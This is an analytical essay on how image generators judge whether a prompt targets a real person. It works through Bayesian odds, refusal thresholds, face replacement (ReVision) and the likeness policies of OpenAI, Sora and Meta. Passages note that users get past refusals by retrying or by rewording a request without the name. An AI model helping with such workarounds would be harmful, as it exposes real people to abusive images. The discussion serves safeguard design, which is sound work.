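Suppose a user asks for a realistic picture of "Ellen Marsh, a senator, asleep at her desk", and the face in the resulting image looks somewhat like Senator Helen Marsh. The requested name is two letter edits from hers, senators appear in many novels, and the face scores below the service's usual similarity threshold.

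Bayes' rule can combine these clues. It is easiest to apply to odds, meaning the chance that the user means the real senator divided by the chance that they don't. Each clue multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

odds after the clue = odds before × P(clue | she is the target) / P(clue | she is not).

Suppose one in 1,000 requests for a picture of a named woman targets Senator Marsh. The other numbers in this table are invented too:

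| Clue | Frequency in requests targeting her | Frequency in other requests | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 0.1% |
| A name two edits from hers | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 4.8% |
| The character is a senator | 60% | 3% | 20 | 50% |
| Partial resemblance | 40% | 4% | 10 | 91% |

None of the three clues alone would raise the probability that the user means the senator above 5%, but together they raise it to about 90%.

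### Counting the same clue twice

The 91% is probably too high, because the clues aren't independent. An image model that has learned the senator's face may draw something like it whenever a prompt combines a similar name with the word "senator", even if the user is a novelist who has never heard of her. Suppose this happens in 25% of innocent requests like this. The ratio for the resemblance is then 40/25, or 1.6, instead of 10, and the probability falls from 91% to about 62%.

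Some clues overlap almost completely. For example, a request about a senator often mentions the Senate chamber. If the system counted the chamber as another 20-to-1 clue, the probability would rise from 50% to 95%, even though the chamber adds hardly any new information.

A safety monitor can also create an overlap if it processes the prompt before the picture, because the name may influence whose face it identifies. Giving the monitor only the picture would avoid this, but the name could still have caused the image model to draw the senator. A developer could measure that effect by generating pictures of invented senators with similar names and counting how many resemble the real one.

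### When to refuse

Let p be the probability that a request targets a real person, H the harm if it does and the service draws the picture, and B the benefit lost if the service refuses a request about someone fictional. Drawing the picture has an expected cost of pH, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. The service should therefore refuse when

pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B / (B + H).

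For a sexual picture, H might be 99 and B 1, which puts the threshold at 1%. For a friendly cartoon, H might be 1 and B 4, which puts it at 80%. The similar name alone gives a probability of 4.8%, which would be enough to refuse a sexual picture of Ellen Marsh. Double counting matters for the cartoon, because the service would refuse it at 91% but draw it at 62%.

H should be the net harm, after subtracting any good the picture does if it depicts the senator. If the public value of a satirical picture outweighs the harm to her, H is negative, and the service should draw the picture even if it is certain that she is the subject.

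### Where the rule is weak

The company that runs the service chooses H and B, but the person in the picture suffers the harm. If the company treats a sexual picture of a real person as 9 times as bad as a wrong refusal, instead of 99 times, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%.

Companies can err by refusing too much or by allowing too much. Joanne Jang, who then led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, warned in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that companies tend to undervalue small everyday pleasures such as memes. She argued that these shouldn't have to be justified against hypothetical worst cases, and that people rarely consider what is lost through inaction. Her point is fair for memes but has less force for sexual pictures, where the worst case is well documented.

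The rule also assumes that a refusal prevents the harm. If a user who wants a picture of a real person has a chance r of getting it anyway by trying again, a refusal prevents only (1 − r)H, and the threshold becomes

B / (B + (1 − r)H).

With r at 48%, as in the earlier example of a user who makes 40 attempts, the threshold for a sexual picture rises from 1% to about 1.9%. It rises because refusals that users can get around achieve less but burden honest users just as much. A higher threshold means fewer refusals, but it would be better to reduce r by judging a series of requests together. If the service refuses the picture of Ellen Marsh and the user then asks for the same scene with an unnamed woman, the estimate for the new request should start near 62%, not at 0.1%.

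People the model can't recognise are harder to handle, because failing to recognise someone is weak evidence that the person is fictional. Suppose 5% of requests for a sexual picture of a named woman target a real one. In the 4chan study described earlier, 55.8% of the targets weren't celebrities. If a check recognises every celebrity and nobody else, finding no match lowers the probability only from 5% to about 2.9%, which is still above the 1% threshold. With these numbers, the service should refuse sexual pictures of anyone with a name, whether or not the check finds a match. A user who wants a picture of an invented character could leave the name out.

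This reasoning protects the pharmacist shown drunk behind her counter less, because the threshold for refusing that picture would be much higher. The service would probably draw it, since it has no information that distinguishes her from an invented pharmacist.

### Responses between drawing and refusing

A service has more than two options. Suppose a user asks for a realistic picture of "Ellen Marsh, a senator" in handcuffs, with H at 10 and B at 4. If the service could only draw or refuse, it should refuse above 29%. This table gives invented costs for six responses, and their expected costs if the probability of a real target is 5% or 62%:

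| Response | Harm left if she is real | Benefit lost if she is fictional | Expected cost at 5% | Expected cost at 62% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Ask, and believe the answer | 6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Drop the name and job | 3 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Draw an obvious cartoon | 2 | 3 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Replace the face | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |

If the probability that the request targets a real person is 5%, complying, asking and replacing the face are about equally good. At 62%, replacing the face is the best choice, because a novelist usually doesn't mind which invented face a character has, but a user who wants to humiliate the senator needs her face. Replacing the face would be useless for an innocent edit of the neighbour's photo, because the user wants his face in the picture.

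DALL·E 3 dropped identifying details by replacing names with general descriptions. This approach works badly if a detail matters to the story, as the character's job does here.

A cartoon is much less likely to deceive anyone, but it can still be cruel, so using one lowers H less for a sexual picture than for a picture of an invented arrest. The service should choose the style itself, because OpenAI's testers found that some changes of style made DALL·E 3's pictures of invented events more believable.

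A refusal is easier to accept if it comes with an alternative. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, ChatGPT's instructions for DALL·E 3 were not to draw politicians or other public figures and to recommend something else. The thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 tries to draw a safe version itself.

Whichever response it chooses, the service should tell the user what it changed. Otherwise a novelist may think the model drew the wrong woman by mistake, and keep trying.

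### Replacing a celebrity's face

*REVISION* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, February 2026, revised July 2026) describes a way to replace a recognised face after the picture is finished. The method, ReVision, doesn't retrain the image model, so it can work with almost any generator.

A vision-language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash in the main tests, checks the picture against a written policy. For each violation, it returns a description of the forbidden content, a description of a safe substitute, the words that link the two, and a box around the area. For Donald Trump, the substitute might be "politician". An editing program then finds the parts of the picture that match those words and redraws them.

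Without the box, the edit can spread to other people. In one example, an edit meant for Brad Pitt also changed the man beside him. ReVision therefore changes only the area where the editor's own mask M overlaps the box G:

M′ = M ∧ G.

Singh and colleagues measured the results with a celebrity detector from Giphy, which gives its confidence that a picture shows a particular person:

| Person | Before | After |
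|---|---|---|
| Brad Pitt | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Donald Trump | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Joe Biden | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Elon Musk | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The detector sometimes matched an edited face to a different celebrity, but with a confidence of only 0.11 to 0.26. On images from earlier research, the score after editing was 0.04 for Taylor Swift and 0.00 for five other celebrities.

The researchers also asked 35 students whether they could recognise forbidden content in 18 original and 18 edited pictures. The students recognised it in about 96% of judgements of the originals and 15% of judgements of the edited versions, or 10% if vague answers such as "superhero" don't count. These percentages cover weapons, nudity, drugs and copyrighted characters as well as public figures, so they don't show how often people still recognised a face.

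Detecting the public figure was harder than replacing the face. Gemini flagged 82.9% of the pictures that were supposed to show a public figure, so about 17% would reach the user unedited. GPT-4o flagged only 61.5%, partly because it declined to answer for 40 of them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller model that anyone can download, never declined but flagged only 60.4%, often missing less prominent people. The test included only five public figures. Its labels came from the prompts, so some apparent misses may be pictures in which the generator failed to draw the public figure.

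Singh and colleagues didn't measure how often the detector flagged strangers. Such a mistake would matter little to most users, since the model would give a fictional detective another face. It would matter more to someone who needs the same face in every panel of a comic.

ReVision is also slow. Gemini took a median of 7.2 seconds per picture, and each edit added another one or two seconds. ReVision would not help private individuals, because the detector has to recognise a person before it can replace their face.

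### Keeping the person and changing the scene

When it is clear who the user means, a service can keep the person's face and change what the person is doing. An internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", includes an example. Reuters reported on the document in August 2025, and Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carries its account. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, which ran to more than 200 pages.

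Under the document's guidelines, Meta's AI should reject outright two sexualised requests about Taylor Swift, including one for a fully nude picture. If a user asked for Swift topless with her hands over her breasts, the AI could deflect with a picture of her "holding an enormous fish". The document showed an acceptable version, in which she held a tuna-sized fish to her chest, beside an unacceptable topless one. *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats* instead describes the acceptable picture as a topless Swift with the fish covering her, but quotes a Meta spokesman saying the guidelines did not permit nude images.

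If Swift is clothed, the fish removes most of the harm and turns the request into a joke. But Swift hasn't agreed to that picture either, and a silly picture may encourage the user to try again. A plain refusal seems better when the request is sexual and the target is certain. Deflection is more useful for requests that are merely unkind.

Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford, told Reuters that producing troubling material is different from letting a user post it. She was discussing the standards more generally, but the distinction also applies to pictures, so a company whose model generates the picture can't treat H as entirely the user's responsibility.

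### Blocking public figures or letting them opt out

Companies have also settled many cases in advance with broad policies. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI tried to block every picture of a public figure because of concerns about disinformation, consent and misrepresentation. This policy was simple to explain and protected famous people who never learned that someone had requested their picture, but it also ruled out nearly all satire of identifiable politicians. It did not protect private individuals, who needed it less because DALL·E 3 took only text prompts and could not copy a face from a photo.

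OpenAI replaced this with an opt-out policy in the GPT-4o image generator, giving educational, historical, satirical and political speech as reasons. Jang added that, for fairness, OpenAI wanted its policies to apply equally to everyone, whatever their status, and did not want to decide who was "important enough" to protect. Anyone its models could depict would be able to decide for themselves whether to opt out.

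BGR complained that OpenAI hadn't said where the opt-out list was or how to join it, and hadn't announced it before releasing the generator. A reader of Jang's essay asked about opt-outs for "normal" people. A list of names would do little to protect private individuals, because people usually depict them by uploading a photo. To block that photo, OpenAI would need to keep the person's face on file.

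An opt-out list also provides very little information about the people who aren't on it. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people would object to being depicted, and that 5% of those 300 hear about the list and join. Of the 985 who remain, 285 object, so the share who object has fallen only from 30% to about 29%. A service that treats silence as consent would be wrong about those 285 people.

The policy is much better for satire, but it isn't ideal for that either, because a senator who dislikes being mocked can opt out, and the generator would then refuse satire of her along with the abuse.

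### Requiring consent

Sora 2 reversed the default for living people by requiring them to opt in before their likeness could appear. This protects people who have never heard of the service, as long as the system detects that a real person is involved, which it doesn't always do. Tom's Guide reports that the actor Bryan Cranston's likeness appeared in Sora videos without his consent. In a joint statement with OpenAI and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Cranston thanked the company for improving its safeguards.

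Dead people can't opt in, and users made videos of Fred Rogers, Tupac Shakur and Robin Williams, according to MPR News (2025). OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful videos. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025), the company recognised "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but said that public figures and their families should have control. Giving families control would let them block unflattering videos of a dead politician as well as abusive ones.

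Requiring consent limits mockery to willing targets. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a law review article, describes how Jake Paul, a celebrity who had invested in OpenAI, let Sora users put him in absurd videos. The videos gained more than a billion views in six days, and Paul jokingly threatened to sue. A senator seeking re-election would probably be less tolerant of such videos, though voters have more reason to want satire of her.

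### Muse Image and public Instagram photos

Meta's Muse Image was the most permissive, because its tagging feature covered every adult with a public Instagram account who hadn't opted out.

The talent agency CAA objected on 8 July, a day after the launch. *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections* (Ray, 2026) quotes the agency's position that nobody should use a person's name, likeness, voice or creative work without "clear, documented consent". Axios reports that SAG-AFTRA advised all Instagram users to opt out and that the consumer group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy.

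Even for people who found the setting, opting out did not remove pictures that other users had already made, according to Bradbury (2026) in *Turn off this Meta setting before someone generates AI images of you*. Bradbury also writes, citing Meta's policy, that people were not notified when their photos were used. Android Authority, however, reports that Meta had said it would notify creators. It adds that finding out afterwards wouldn't solve much for people who didn't want their photos used.

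Notifying the person would still have been better than nothing, and Meta was unusually well placed to do it. Because of the tag, it could even have asked a private individual for permission before generating anything. A service that receives an untagged photo of the neighbour has no way to contact him.

On 10 July, three days after the launch, Meta announced in *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available. Users can still edit and combine photos with Muse Image, so someone who has saved a picture of the neighbour presumably doesn't need the tag.

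### How the policies compare

| Policy | Private individuals | Satire | People who never learn they were depicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block all public figures (DALL·E 3) | Not covered, but the model couldn't copy a photo | Mostly blocked | Protected if the checks recognise them |
| Allow, with an opt-out (GPT-4o) | Rely on the content rules | Allowed until the target opts out | Rely on the content rules |
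| Require consent (Sora 2 at launch) | Protected if the checks notice a real person | Only of people who agree | Protected if the checks notice a real person |
| Use public accounts by default (Muse Image, 7–10 July) | Included if their account was public | Allowed within the content rules | Rely on the content rules |

Requiring consent is the best default for private individuals and for people who never find out they were depicted, but an opt-out is better for satire of powerful people. Combining the two seems to require deciding who counts as a public figure, which Jang wanted to avoid.

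A service could avoid most of that decision by looking at where the likeness comes from. If the user supplies a photo, the person shown has to consent. If the model can already draw the person from their name, the service allows the picture, subject to its content rules. OpenAI's written rules in 2025 came close to this. OpenAI allowed pictures of named public figures, and its *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to edit images of any real individual without explicit consent, though this instruction was not a check that they had it.

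This approach would misclassify some people. A crime victim whose photo appeared on hundreds of news sites may be easy for a model to draw, but never chose public life. An opt-out would still be useful for such people, and relatives or a lawyer should be able to request it for them.
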